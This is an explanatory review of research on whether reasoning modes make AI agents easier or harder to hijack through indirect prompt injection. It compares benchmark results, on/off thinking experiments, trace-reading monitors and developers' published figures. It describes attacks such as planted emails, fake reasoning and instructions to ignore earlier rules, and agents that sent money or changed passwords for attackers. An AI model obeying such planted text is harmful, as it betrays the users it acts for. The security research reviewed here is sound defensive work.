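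Neither score is clearly the right one. People labelled a sample of runs and thought the agent had complied in 60 of them, but the judge missed 24 of those. The sample deliberately included many disputed cases, so the judge probably does better on ordinary ones. The software check misses an agent that starts to comply but leaves no trace, and it sometimes counts an innocent command as compliance because it looks like the attack.

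The two groups may also have differed little in how much they reasoned. INFUSE requires every model to write a short section of thoughts before each command, so the standard models did some reasoning too, as in the OMNI-LEAK experiment. Some of the thinking-capable models may have done little extra reasoning at their default settings.

### Ability and length of run in INFUSE

In INFUSE, the link between ability and attack success was about as weak as in the Arena. Attack success had a correlation of −0.28 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and problem solving across academic subjects. This figure comes from a chart of 16 of the 19 models, which omits GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, all of which can reason. Adding them could move the correlation either way, since GPT-5 had a high attack success rate and GPT-5.4 a fairly low one.

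Run length correlated more strongly with hijacking, at about 0.50. Models that took more steps to do the same tasks without an attack were hijacked more often when attacked. One possible explanation is that each extra step gives the agent another chance to read the planted text and follow it.

If so, a given model should also fail more often on tasks that take it longer. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by removing the differences between models' averages and comparing runs within each model. The correlation was then about zero across more than 21,000 runs.

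So the extra steps are probably not what makes these models vulnerable. Models that habitually take many steps may differ in some other way, such as being more likely to carry out any extra task they find in a file. The correlation of 0.50 could also be partly luck, since with 15 models it falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that longer runs cause more hijacking.

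### Three pairs of models and 35 types of prompt

An older study, *Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025), offers a more direct comparison by pairing three reasoning models with standard models from the same families. It reported average attack success rates of 42.5% for the reasoning models and 45.5% for the standard ones.

The researchers sent adversarial text to each model and checked whether the response complied. Most of the attacks were jailbreaks or requests for harmful output, and none required the model to work through a task with tools, as an agent would. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about whether a planted email could make an agent send data to a stranger.

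They used 35 types of prompt in seven categories, with very uneven numbers in each.

| Category | Types of prompt | Standard models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play jailbreaks | 17 | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Requests for malware | 4 | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Web scripts that could steal a visitor's data | 4 | 33.1% | 4.4% |
| Hidden control codes for a terminal | 2 | 49.4% | 53.2% |
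| Adversarial suffix (odd text added at the end) | 1 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Jailbreaks written by an automated search | 1 | 30.8% | 63.0% |

The reasoning models' overall advantage depends on this mixture. If each category counts equally, their average becomes 45.1%, slightly worse than the standard models' 44.4%. Because the three-point difference reverses under another reasonable weighting, it is not good evidence that either class is harder to hijack.

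The differences by category are much larger, but their direction varies between model families. Jailbreaks from the automated search succeeded 81.5% of the time against DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and 3.7% against DeepSeek-V3, its standard counterpart. In the Llama family, the reasoning model was safer, at 25.9% compared with 48.1%. The published percentages in this category are all consistent with only 27 responses per model, probably from nine prompts sampled three times each. The DeepSeek gap is too wide to be explained by random variation between responses, but a different set of prompts might not reproduce it.

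The pairs also vary in how well they match. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 have the same number of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and came out within about two months of each other. In the Llama pair, the standard model comes from Meta and has 70 billion parameters, while the reasoning model comes from NVIDIA and has 49 billion. The standard Qwen model is specialised for programming. Differences within the Llama and Qwen pairs could easily come from training unrelated to reasoning.

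### The b3 benchmark found a benefit for most models

The best evidence that reasoning helps comes from b3, a benchmark from the security company Lakera and its collaborators. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, some with reasoning both on and off. Most of the models tested both ways were more secure with reasoning on. The exceptions were two very small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 Nano, which became less secure. Bazinska and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only once a model reaches a certain size.

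b3 does not run a whole agent. It takes a snapshot of the moment when the model reads the attacker's text, gives the model everything that an agent would have in its context, and scores the next response. This lets every model face exactly the same situation, whereas in a full run two agents might never read the same files. The disadvantage is that b3 cannot measure whether an attack would survive the remaining steps.

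The benchmark covers ten invented applications, such as a travel planner that reads a malicious website and a legal assistant that retrieves a poisoned document. Six of the ten involve indirect attacks. Each application comes in three versions: one with a simple system prompt, one with a more careful prompt, and one in which the same model also judges its own output.

Bazinska and colleagues collected attacks by turning the applications into a game. Its 947 players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The team reran the successful ones on seven models and kept the 210 with the highest average scores. They then tested each model with 21 attacks in each of the 30 situations, running each attack five times, which produced 3,150 responses per model.

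Even in b3, which model is used predicts security better than whether it reasons. The most secure entry was Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning and then Haiku 4.5 without it. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, yet even with reasoning off it beat every reasoning model from other developers. More capable models were generally more secure, but the two most capable, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked only 8th and 14th.

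Some features of b3 may have favoured reasoning models. In a third of the situations, the model checks its own output, which gives a reasoning model a second chance to reason. The team also chose attacks by their average success on seven older models, most of which were standard models or ran without a long reasoning stage by default. Those attacks may work less well on reasoning models than attacks written for them. Unlike AgentDojo, b3 also does not check whether models still do their ordinary work, so overcautious models could score well.

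Bazinska and colleagues note that their finding contradicts the results of the 2025 competition behind the ART benchmark. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, which reports those results, calls its evidence on reasoning inconclusive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly more resistant with reasoning on, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons, was no more resistant than Gemini models that don't. When the competition's researchers replayed successful attacks against other models, the most vulnerable included o3-mini, a reasoning model, and Llama 3.3 70B, a standard one.

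The competition also found no consistent link between capability and attack success rate. The small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini come from the same developer and scored similarly on the science test, but their attack success rates differed substantially, so neither reasoning nor general ability can explain the gap.

The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. ART's attacks are so strong that most models fail in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts, so a modest benefit from reasoning would be hard to detect. b3 also includes newer models, such as the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families, whose developers may have trained them to use their reasoning against injections. Nobody has yet tested these explanations by running both sets of attacks on the same models with and without reasoning.

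### What else differs between the groups

A model's developer seems to matter more than whether the model reasons. Attacks on each of the three Claude models in the Arena succeeded between 0.5% and 1.3% of the time, whether thinking was on or off. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both had thinking on and score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe predict its resistance better than its capability does.

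Release dates are another problem, because developers have added reasoning and improved security training over the same period. INFUSE's standard models include GPT-3.5 Turbo and several small open models from 2024, while its thinking-capable models come from 2025 and 2026. The newer models may be safer because their developers trained them against more attacks, which would improve the reasoning models' average whether or not reasoning helped.

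Old and weak models can also look safer than they are. GPT-3.5 Turbo completed only 17.5% of INFUSE's ordinary tasks. Attacks influenced it in 16.8% of runs according to the judge, but the software check detected traces of a completed attack in 7.5%, perhaps because the model often failed at the attacker's task too. This would make the standard group look safer, so mixing old and new models could bias a comparison in either direction.

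Model size has shown no consistent effect on resistance to hijacking. Bazinska and colleagues found that larger models were no more secure than smaller ones from the same family when reasoning was off, though size helped modestly when it was on. In INFUSE, the larger Llama and Gemma models resisted better than the smaller ones, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did worse than the 14-billion-parameter version.

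Safeguards that outsiders can't see may also affect comparisons between models. Researchers usually reach a commercial model through its developer's servers, which may filter inputs or outputs, but they can run an open model without such filters. Bazinska and colleagues warn that this affects their comparison of closed and open models. It could also affect comparisons of reasoning and standard models, if more of the reasoning models are commercial. Dziemian and colleagues asked developers to turn such filters off, which makes the Arena's results a better measure of the models themselves.

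The software around the model can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in INFUSE and replayed them with the same models and tasks in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, where only 22.4% succeeded again. Some would probably have failed on a second try in the original software too, but the models' ranking also changed, so a ranking from one program may not hold in another. In a separate test on five models and particularly vulnerable tasks, telling the agent to ignore instructions in files and program output cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. The differences between the group averages for reasoning and standard models are all much smaller than that.

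Researchers could separate these influences statistically if they had many models that share a developer, size and release date but differ in whether they reason. The Arena has only 13 models, from nine developers, and the three with thinking on come from three different developers.

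## Does switching reasoning on make the same model safer?

Switching reasoning on makes some models safer and others easier to hijack. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on five models with thinking mode off and on. With it on, attacks succeeded less often against two models, more often against two others and about as often against the fifth. Other researchers' comparisons are also mixed, so a developer can't assume that switching reasoning on will make a model safer.

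### What comparing a model with itself rules out

Two modes of one model share a developer, size, release date and security training, so none of these can explain a difference between the modes. But switching modes can change more than the reasoning. Alibaba recommends different sampling settings, which control how much chance enters into the choice of each token, for the two modes of its Qwen3 models. The mode may also affect whether a model uses its tools. Jia and colleagues dropped Granite-3.3-8B after a pilot. Without thinking, it answered or questioned the user instead of calling a tool, and with thinking, it described its tool calls in prose without making them.

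A model with thinking switched off isn't quite a standard model, because its training included reasoning. So on/off results are most useful for picking a mode after choosing a model, and are weaker evidence about whether to choose a reasoning model.

### Rerunning an episode from the moment the agent reads the attack

An indirect injection has no effect until the agent reads it. Jia and colleagues therefore recorded attacked episodes in AgentDojo and replayed each one up to the step where the planted text is in the agent's prompt, which they call the exposure state. Replaying the recorded tool calls restored the simulated bank, mailbox or chat to the same condition, and the team checked that the rebuilt prompt matched the recorded one byte for byte.

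From there the agent ran freely to the end of the episode. Jia and colleagues repeated this from each exposure state, usually eight times with thinking off and four times with it on, and analysed 18,091 runs. Of the exposure states, 117 came from AgentDojo's banking setting, 95 from Slack, 202 from the office workspace and 107 from travel.

The main attack was AgentDojo's default one, which presents the planted instruction as a message from the user. A run counted as a success for the attacker if the agent took an action that changed something and included the attacker's details, such as an account number or an email address. AgentDojo's own check is stricter because it requires the agent to achieve the attacker's whole goal, so a transfer to the attacker's account with the wrong subject line counts as a success in the table below but not under AgentDojo's check.

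| Model | Setting | Attack success, thinking off | Attack success, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | All four | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B (Alibaba) | Banking | 94% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | Banking and Slack | 62% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B (NVIDIA) | Banking | 6% | 51% |
| SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) | Banking and Slack | 13% | 12% |

These rates are high partly because every run starts after the agent has opened the planted text. Whether reasoning raises or lowers the rates matters more here than how high they are.

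Model size doesn't explain why thinking makes some models safer and others more vulnerable. Bazinska and colleagues suggested, based on their b3 results, that reasoning helps only once a model reaches a certain size. But Qwen3-8B and Nemotron both have about eight billion parameters, and thinking made one safer and the other far more vulnerable. Qwen3-14B was also no safer than Qwen3-8B. Even with thinking on, it followed the attacker in 69% of banking runs, compared with 60% for Qwen3-8B with thinking off.

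Nemotron's rise is the largest change in the table and the hardest to interpret. Jia and colleagues don't report how well each model did the user's task in either mode. If Nemotron handles tools badly without thinking, its 6% may reflect incompetence more than resistance, and thinking may have made it better at tasks in general, including the attacker's.

On 30 of the states, DeepSeek-v4-flash, a newer model, complied in none of 60 runs without thinking and one of 60 with it. The model resisted well in both modes, but these results provide very little evidence about the effect of turning thinking on, because there was almost no compliance for it to reduce.

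For Qwen3-8B, the benefit of reasoning varied a good deal between settings and attacks. Attack success fell from 60% to 38% in banking and from 78% to 67% in Slack, but only from 49% to 44% in travel and from 8% to 6% in the workspace. In banking, reasoning cut the success of the default attack by 22 percentage points, but cut that of two others by only 7 points each. One of those two tells the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. The model reasoned for about as long against all three attacks (a median of 1,087 to 1,202 tokens), so the length of its reasoning alone doesn't explain the larger benefit against the default attack.

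Qwen3's different sampling settings could have caused the fall, so Jia and colleagues checked this. They ran the banking tests with thinking off but with the sampling settings of thinking mode, and attack success was 59% instead of 60%. Switching thinking on at those same settings brought it down to 38%. Almost all of the effect therefore comes from the thinking. (Nemotron, Gemini 2.5 Flash and SmolLM3 used the same sampling settings in both modes anyway.)

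A lower average can also hide new weaknesses. Qwen3-8B's compliance rates in individual states stayed nearly the same when only the sampling settings changed, with a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation was only 0.61 when the thinking mode changed. Thinking therefore affected which situations were dangerous as well as how many, so a company that tested its agent in one mode would have to test it again before switching.

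The study has other limits. The models are small or old by late-2026 standards. All the results come from AgentDojo, and the attacks were static. The exposure states came from episodes that Qwen3-8B produced with thinking off, so Gemini and Nemotron continued from another model's history. Thinking might also affect earlier steps, such as which documents an agent opens, but this design leaves those out.

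Changing the prompt format affected attack success about as much as thinking did. Jia and colleagues kept thinking off and moved the tool descriptions from the system prompt to a position after the newest tool output. Attack success on Qwen3-8B fell from 48% to 29% in banking and from 68% to 54% in Slack. The effect of thinking in one piece of software may therefore be a poor predictor of its effect in another.

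### How much depends on the situation, and how much on the run

Very different agents can have the same attack success rate of 50%. Suppose three agents each face the same four emails, all containing planted instructions. The table gives the probability that each agent follows them.

| Agent | Email 1 | Email 2 | Email 3 | Email 4 | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| B | 90% | 70% | 30% | 10% | 0.4 |
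| C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Knowing which email has arrived is enough to predict what will happen with agent A. It doesn't help with agent C, because the outcome depends entirely on what the model happens to write after reading the email.

Jia and colleagues measure this with the read-time share, V, which is the part of the variation in outcomes that the exposure state already determines:

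V = Var[p(s)] ÷ ȳ(1 − ȳ)

Here p(s) is the probability that the agent complies from state s, Var[p(s)] is the variance of those probabilities across states, and ȳ is the overall compliance rate. If a run scores 1 when the agent complies and 0 when it doesn't, the variance of the scores is ȳ(1 − ȳ). This is the sum of the variance between states and the variance between runs from the same state, and V is the share that lies between states.

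For agent B, ȳ is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The four probabilities differ from 0.5 by 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The squares of these differences average 0.1, and 0.1 ÷ 0.25 gives a V of 0.4.

In the real experiment, the team estimated each probability from only four or eight runs per state. Chance makes such estimates more spread out than the true probabilities, so the calculation corrects for the number of runs.

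| Model | Setting | V, thinking off | V, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | All four | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B | Banking | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | Banking | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Banking and Slack | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Banking and Slack | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without thinking, Qwen3-8B behaved much like agent A. In banking, it complied in 97% of new runs from states where it had complied in the original episode, and in 6% of new runs from states where it had resisted. With thinking on, V fell from 0.91 to 0.62 (95% confidence interval for the drop, 0.22 to 0.38). The share of states from which the model complied in some runs and resisted in others rose from 7% to 28%.

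Jia and colleagues predicted the fall in V in writing before they ran the experiments, so it is less likely to be a pattern found by searching through the data. The sampling control also supports the result. In banking, V stayed at about 0.9 when only the sampling settings changed and dropped to 0.66 when thinking was turned on. The results for Qwen3-14B and Gemini are less certain, because the confidence intervals for their drops include zero. Under AgentDojo's stricter definition of success, most of the intervals exclude zero, but the one for Gemini's two settings combined does not.

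When V falls, more of the outcome depends on what happens after the agent reads the attack. The fall doesn't make an agent safer or less safe, since V fell for both Nemotron and Qwen3-8B while their attack success rates moved in opposite directions.

This can happen even with thinking switched off. SmolLM3's V was 0.25 in both modes, so its behaviour was already erratic without thinking. In one run it wrote that the planted request had nothing to do with its task, then transferred money to the attacker's account in its next tool call.

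### The outcome takes shape during the reasoning

A lower V could mean that the reasoning influences the outcome, or only that the final action has become more random. To tell these apart, Jia and colleagues looked at states where the model had complied in some thinking runs and resisted in others. They cut each run's reasoning trace after 30%, 50% or 70% of its length and had the model continue from the cut four times. The continuations would vary as much as fresh runs from the same state if the unfinished trace had no influence, and would all end the same way if it had already determined the outcome.

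The table gives the share of the variation between runs from the same state that the unfinished trace determined.

| Reasoning written so far | Qwen3-8B, banking | Qwen3-8B, Slack | Qwen3-14B, banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 70% | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

In banking, the exposure state determines 66% of the total variation for Qwen3-8B with thinking on. Adding the first 30% of the reasoning trace raises this to 78%, the first 50% to 84%, and the first 70% to 87%. The trace is therefore more than an after-the-fact account of a choice already made. For Qwen3-14B, the determined share changed little between 30% and 50% of the reasoning and then doubled, so some of the outcome was settled late. These figures come from only 32 to 39 states per column, and their confidence intervals are wide.

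Noticing the attack early did not reliably protect the agent. It discussed the planted text in most of the runs where it complied and in nearly half of those where it resisted, usually early in the trace.

A reasoning trace can also lead to compliance without mentioning the attack. In one banking run, the model looked for last month's bill and concluded halfway through its reasoning that the user's message was unclear and might be a test. By then it had written nothing about a password or the planted instruction. The model then changed the account password, as the attacker wanted, both in that run and in all four continuations from the halfway point.

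This makes it difficult to build a safeguard that reads the trace and intervenes before the agent acts. Jia and colleagues had other models read unfinished traces and estimate the chance of compliance. They then compared pairs of runs from the same state, one that complied and one that resisted. The score was the share of pairs in which the complying run had received the higher estimate, so guessing would give 0.50. With 30% of the banking traces written, GPT-4o scored 0.50, and DeepSeek-v4-flash scored 0.74 with its own thinking mode on. The best possible score at that point was about 0.78.

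A check that takes more computation came just as close. It runs the agent forward several times from the unfinished trace, inside a copy of the environment, and gives the resulting tool calls to a judge model. With GPT-5 as the judge, this method scored 0.76 at the same point, even though GPT-5 wasn't given the planted instruction. The copy has to be isolated, because otherwise the agent could do real damage during the check, such as sending money.

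### Why one run per task can mislead

Many benchmarks, including Nguyen and colleagues' INFUSE, run each combination of task and attack once. Thinking agents often give a different result on a second run, so testing them only once per combination is harder to justify.

If an agent complies with probability p in some state, two runs from that state agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Averaging over all states gives

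agreement = 1 − 2(1 − V) × ȳ(1 − ȳ)

Repeated runs of the invented agent B would agree 70% of the time. Agreement is lowest when V is small and attacks succeed about half the time. Even when V is small, agreement can be high if attacks nearly always fail or nearly always succeed.

Jia and colleagues measured agreement directly. They also simulated running each state only once in each mode, and counted how often the comparison would show a difference in the wrong direction.

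| Model and setting | Agreement, thinking off | Agreement, thinking on | Effect of thinking on attack success | Wrong direction with single runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, banking | 0.95 | 0.83 | −22.9 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, Slack | 0.93 | 0.77 | −12.5 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, workspace | 0.99 | 0.94 | −2.6 points | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B, travel | 0.95 | 0.68 | −4.6 points | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B, banking | 0.98 | 0.85 | −24.6 points | 0% |
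| Nemotron-Nano-8B, banking | 0.95 | 0.65 | +44.9 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, banking and Slack | 0.77 | 0.81 | +18.5 points | 0% |
| SmolLM3-3B, banking and Slack | 0.83 | 0.84 | −0.7 points | 43% |

(Some effects differ slightly from the earlier figures because runs that hit the length limit count as failed attacks here.)

With thinking on, two runs from the same state agreed in 65% to 94% of cases. This variation between runs largely averages out over a hundred or more states, so it does not undermine the effects of 12 points or more, but it can distort small ones. In travel, thinking lowered attack success by 4.6 points, but 14% of the simulated single-run comparisons showed an increase instead, and another 25% showed less than half of the true effect.

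Judging an individual task takes even more runs. For a 90% chance that the majority result matches the more likely outcome, researchers need only one run per task for Qwen3-8B without thinking. With thinking, they need three in banking, seven in Slack and eleven in travel, and they need seventeen for Nemotron.

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had the same problem. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models, many failed. Even for the Claude and GPT models, where reruns succeeded fairly often, the success rate was only somewhere above 50%. Some attacks were presumably in the collection because they had succeeded once by luck.

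Extra runs can't make up for too few scenarios. *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (Madhusudhanan, 2026) tested Sarvam-105B on four scenarios, each in English, Tamil and Tanglish, a mixture of the two. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 12 cases without thinking and 1 of 11 with it. Four cases changed from success to failure and none changed the other way. If thinking had no effect and each change were equally likely to go in either direction, all four would still go the same way about one time in eight, so the difference could be due to chance.

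Madhusudhanan then ran a preregistered follow-up with four new scenarios, and the apparent benefit disappeared. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 12 cases with thinking off and 3 of 12 with it on. The settings removed nearly all randomness from the model's output, so the reversal probably came from the choice of scenarios. Repeating the first four scenarios many times would have made the pilot's result look more reliable without showing whether it held in other scenarios.

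### Kimi K2 improved and Qwen-Flash got worse

In a larger comparison, Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks from the Arena competition and reran them on several models. Kimi K2 cannot process images, so they tested it only on the 2,449 attacks that don't involve a screen. These succeeded 35% of the time with thinking off and 30% with it on.

With so many attacks, run-to-run noise would almost never produce a five-point gap. The true benefit may be even larger, because some of the attacks were included for having already beaten the thinking version in the competition, whereas the version without thinking joined only for the rerun. However, Dziemian and colleagues list the two versions as separate models, so differences in training may have contributed to the gap. This makes it a less clean test of switching reasoning on than the Qwen3 one.

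Thinking had the opposite effect on Qwen-Flash, a commercial model from Alibaba. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested the model with and without thinking, using four kinds of attack in each of AgentDojo's four settings. Thinking raised the attack success rate in 14 of the 16 comparisons. The two exceptions were both in the Slack setting, where the rate fell by 4 and 6 points from 90% or more. Averaged over all 16, the rate rose from 52% to 70%.

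One of the four attacks was AgentDojo's default, the same kind that Jia and colleagues used on Qwen3-8B.

| Setting | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen-Flash, off | Qwen-Flash, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 60% | 38% | 33% | 66% |
| Slack | 78% | 67% | 47% | 71% |
| Travel | 49% | 44% | 27% | 44% |
| Workspace | 8% | 6% | 12% | 16% |

Two models from the same developer, facing the same kind of attack on the same benchmark, reacted to thinking in opposite ways in all four settings. In banking, thinking raised the attack success rate against Qwen-Flash from 33.33% to 65.97%, far more than run-to-run noise could explain. The success rates themselves can't be compared across the two studies, because the teams counted success differently and Jia and colleagues started only from states where the agent could see the attack.

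Deng and colleagues suggest that reasoning made the model better at carrying out the attacker's goals but not at spotting attacks. They measured only one model, so they can't show that this holds for others.

A different kind of test gives some reason to doubt that thinking helps models spot attacks. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) compared the two modes in Gemini, Claude and GPT models whose only task was to classify a prompt as an attack or as harmless. Every model had a lower F1 score with thinking on. The F1 score combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, so a lower score can come from more false alarms, which would annoy users but wouldn't let an attacker in. The test also allowed little thinking, since the Gemini and Claude models had only 1,024 tokens to think with and the GPT models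 ran at low effort.

Few independent tests compare the newest models with reasoning on and off. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6-Terra but did not compare it with reasoning off. Attack success on one benchmark fell from 19.4% at low effort, the lowest setting compared, to 17.6% at high effort. For recent Claude models, the on/off figures come from Anthropic's own tests. In the first competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, the most successful strategy was to plant fake reasoning for the agent to continue. Most of the models had reasoning off, so the organisers don't know whether the strategy works as well on models that generate their own reasoning. They plan to run models in both modes in their next competition, where participants could adapt their attacks to each mode.

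## What do developers' tests show for the newest models?

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, resists prompt injection far better than Opus 4.8 from two months earlier, whether thinking is on or off. In Anthropic's coding tests, thinking usually made Claude models safer, but in its web browsing tests, thinking made little difference or made them easier to hijack. Other large developers have published much less, so nearly all the detailed figures are about Claude and come from Anthropic, which sells it.

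### Anthropic's results by type of work

When developers release a new model, they often publish a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The table below combines results from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Opus 4.8 (May) and Opus 5 (July).

The tests cover four kinds of work. Anthropic tested agents that call tools on 19 scenarios, using the indirect attacks in ART. Shade, an automated attacker, made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. The browser test allowed 10 attempts per scenario and used 389 scenarios in February and 129 from May onwards.

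All figures are percentages. Where a cell has two figures, the first is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, and the second is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The ART figures are success rates within 100 attempts.

| Test | Model | No safeguards, thinking on | No safeguards, thinking off | Safeguards, thinking on | Safeguards, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
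| Tools (ART) | Opus 4.6 | 21.7 | 14.8 | – | – |
| Tools (ART) | Sonnet 4.6 | 15.9 | 20.7 | – | – |
| Tools (ART) | Opus 4.7 | 6.0 | 4.8 | – | – |
| Tools (ART) | Opus 4.8 | 9.6 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Coding, February | Opus 4.6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Coding, from May | Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7 / 90.0 | 45.3 / 100 | 3.0 / 80.0 | 8.7 / 100 |
| Coding, from May | Opus 4.7 | 2.3 / 60.0 | 10.4 / 92.5 | 0.43 / 25.0 | 1.8 / 52.5 |
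| Coding, from May | Opus 4.8 | 7.0 / 57.5 | 17.4 / 95.0 | 2.1 / 37.5 | 4.1 / 65.0 |
| Coding, from May | Sonnet 5 | 0.31 / 17.5 | 0.29 / 15.0 | 0.09 / 12.5 | 0.13 / 12.5 |
| Coding, from May | Mythos 5 | 0.45 / 20.0 | – | 0.41 / 27.5 | – |
| Coding, from May | Opus 5 | 0.56 / 32.5 | 0.41 / 20.0 | 0.18 / 10.0 | 0.18 / 10.0 |
| Computer use, February | Opus 4.6 | 17.8 / 78.6 | 20.0 / 85.7 | 9.7 / 57.1 | 10.0 / 64.3 |
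| Computer use, from May | Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0 / 42.9 | 14.4 / 64.3 | 6.2 / 64.3 | 6.3 / 78.6 |
| Computer use, from May | Opus 4.7 | 0.46 / 7.1 | 0.39 / 21.4 | 0.61 / 14.3 | 0.50 / 35.7 |
| Computer use, from May | Opus 4.8 | 7.1 / 50.0 | 6.2 / 64.3 | 5.1 / 57.1 | 3.8 / 64.3 |
| Computer use, from May | Sonnet 5 | 2.3 / 28.6 | 6.0 / 50.0 | 1.5 / 28.6 | 3.8 / 50.0 |
| Computer use, from May | Mythos 5 | 0.82 / 28.6 | – | 0.46 / 21.4 | – |
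| Computer use, from May | Opus 5 | 0.54 / 7.1 | 0.39 / 7.1 | 0.25 / 7.1 | 0.43 / 7.1 |
| Browser, February | Opus 4.6 | 0.29 / 2.1 | 0.49 / 2.8 | – | 0.08 / 0.8 |
| Browser, from May | Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7 / 76.0 | 47.3 / 76.7 | 23.6 / 46.5 | 12.5 / 30.2 |
| Browser, from May | Opus 4.7 | 40.0 / 78.3 | 41.1 / 74.2 | 4.2 / 12.4 | 1.4 / 8.5 |
| Browser, from May | Opus 4.8 | 31.5 / 62.8 | 17.8 / 46.5 | 0.5 / 3.9 | 0 / 0 |
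| Browser, from May | Sonnet 5 | 0.93 / 7.0 | 1.0 / 5.4 | 0 / 0 (auto mode) | 0 / 0 (auto mode) |
| Browser, from May | Mythos 5 | 29.7 / 55.0 | – | 0 / 0 (auto mode) | – |
| Browser, from May | Opus 5 | 3.7 / 8.5 | 4.3 / 11.6 | 0 / 0 (auto mode) | 0 / 0 (auto mode) |

Auto mode is a stronger set of safeguards that Anthropic used in its July browser test. The company doesn't offer its Mythos 5 model for general use.

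The February rows are not comparable with later ones because Anthropic changed the coding attacker and the browser scenarios after February. It may also have changed the computer-use attacker.

### Thinking helped in coding but not in the browser

Opus 4.6, sometimes cited as a model that thinking made easier to hijack, had mixed results. On ART, attacks succeeded within 100 attempts 21.7% of the time with thinking on and 14.8% with it off. In computer use, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time with thinking on and 20.0% with it off.

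Neither difference is strong evidence. The ART test has 19 scenarios, so a difference of seven percentage points is little more than one scenario. In computer use, attackers eventually succeeded in 11 of the 14 scenarios with thinking on and 12 with it off.

Anthropic couldn't investigate the ART result because it has no access to the scenarios or what the model wrote in them. It noted that thinking had made previous Claude models more resistant. That may be true on ART, but Anthropic reported exceptions in the same card. In computer use, attacks on Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 41.8% of the time with thinking on and 19.0% with it off. In the browser, both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 were slightly more vulnerable with thinking on.

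Opus 4.8 is a much better example of thinking helping in one setting and hurting in another. Without safeguards, Shade defeated it in 23 of 40 coding scenarios with thinking on and 38 with it off. In the browser, attackers defeated it in 81 of 129 scenarios with thinking on and 60 with it off. If thinking made no difference, a gap as large as the coding one would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests, and one as large as the browser gap about once in a hundred.

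The other models broadly fit this pattern. The three cards compare nine Claude models without safeguards, with thinking on and off. In coding, thinking cut the attack success rate per attempt by at least 40% for five models, and the other four had rates below 0.6% in both modes. In the browser, thinking raised the rate for five models by between 1 and 14 percentage points and lowered it for the other four by little more than one point at most.

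The difference between the coding and browser results may come from who wrote the attacks rather than from the type of work. An automated attacker wrote the coding attacks, while professional red-teamers (people hired to test a system by attacking it) wrote the browser attacks used from May onwards. Thinking might help only against machine-written attacks. However, the February browser test also used an automated attacker, and thinking didn't help Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 in that test.

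Anthropic also doesn't report whether the red-teamers practised on a model with thinking on or off. Attacks developed against one mode might work less well against the other, which could produce a gap even if both modes were equally easy to attack.

### What the safeguards add

VentureBeat compared developers' disclosures in mid-2026 and found that the 31.5% success rate for prompt injection attempts against Opus 4.8's browser agent was the highest published that spring. It reported that the rate fell to 0.5% with safeguards on, and to zero when thinking was also off. With thinking off and no safeguards, 17.8% of attempts succeeded.

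The main safeguard is a set of probes, small detectors trained on the model's internal activity. They inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. Auto mode adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both the probes and the classifier. With auto mode on, one attempt in 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8 in each thinking mode.

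No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes the model as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software, but that depends on auto mode. Without it, attackers succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios with thinking on and in 15 with thinking off.

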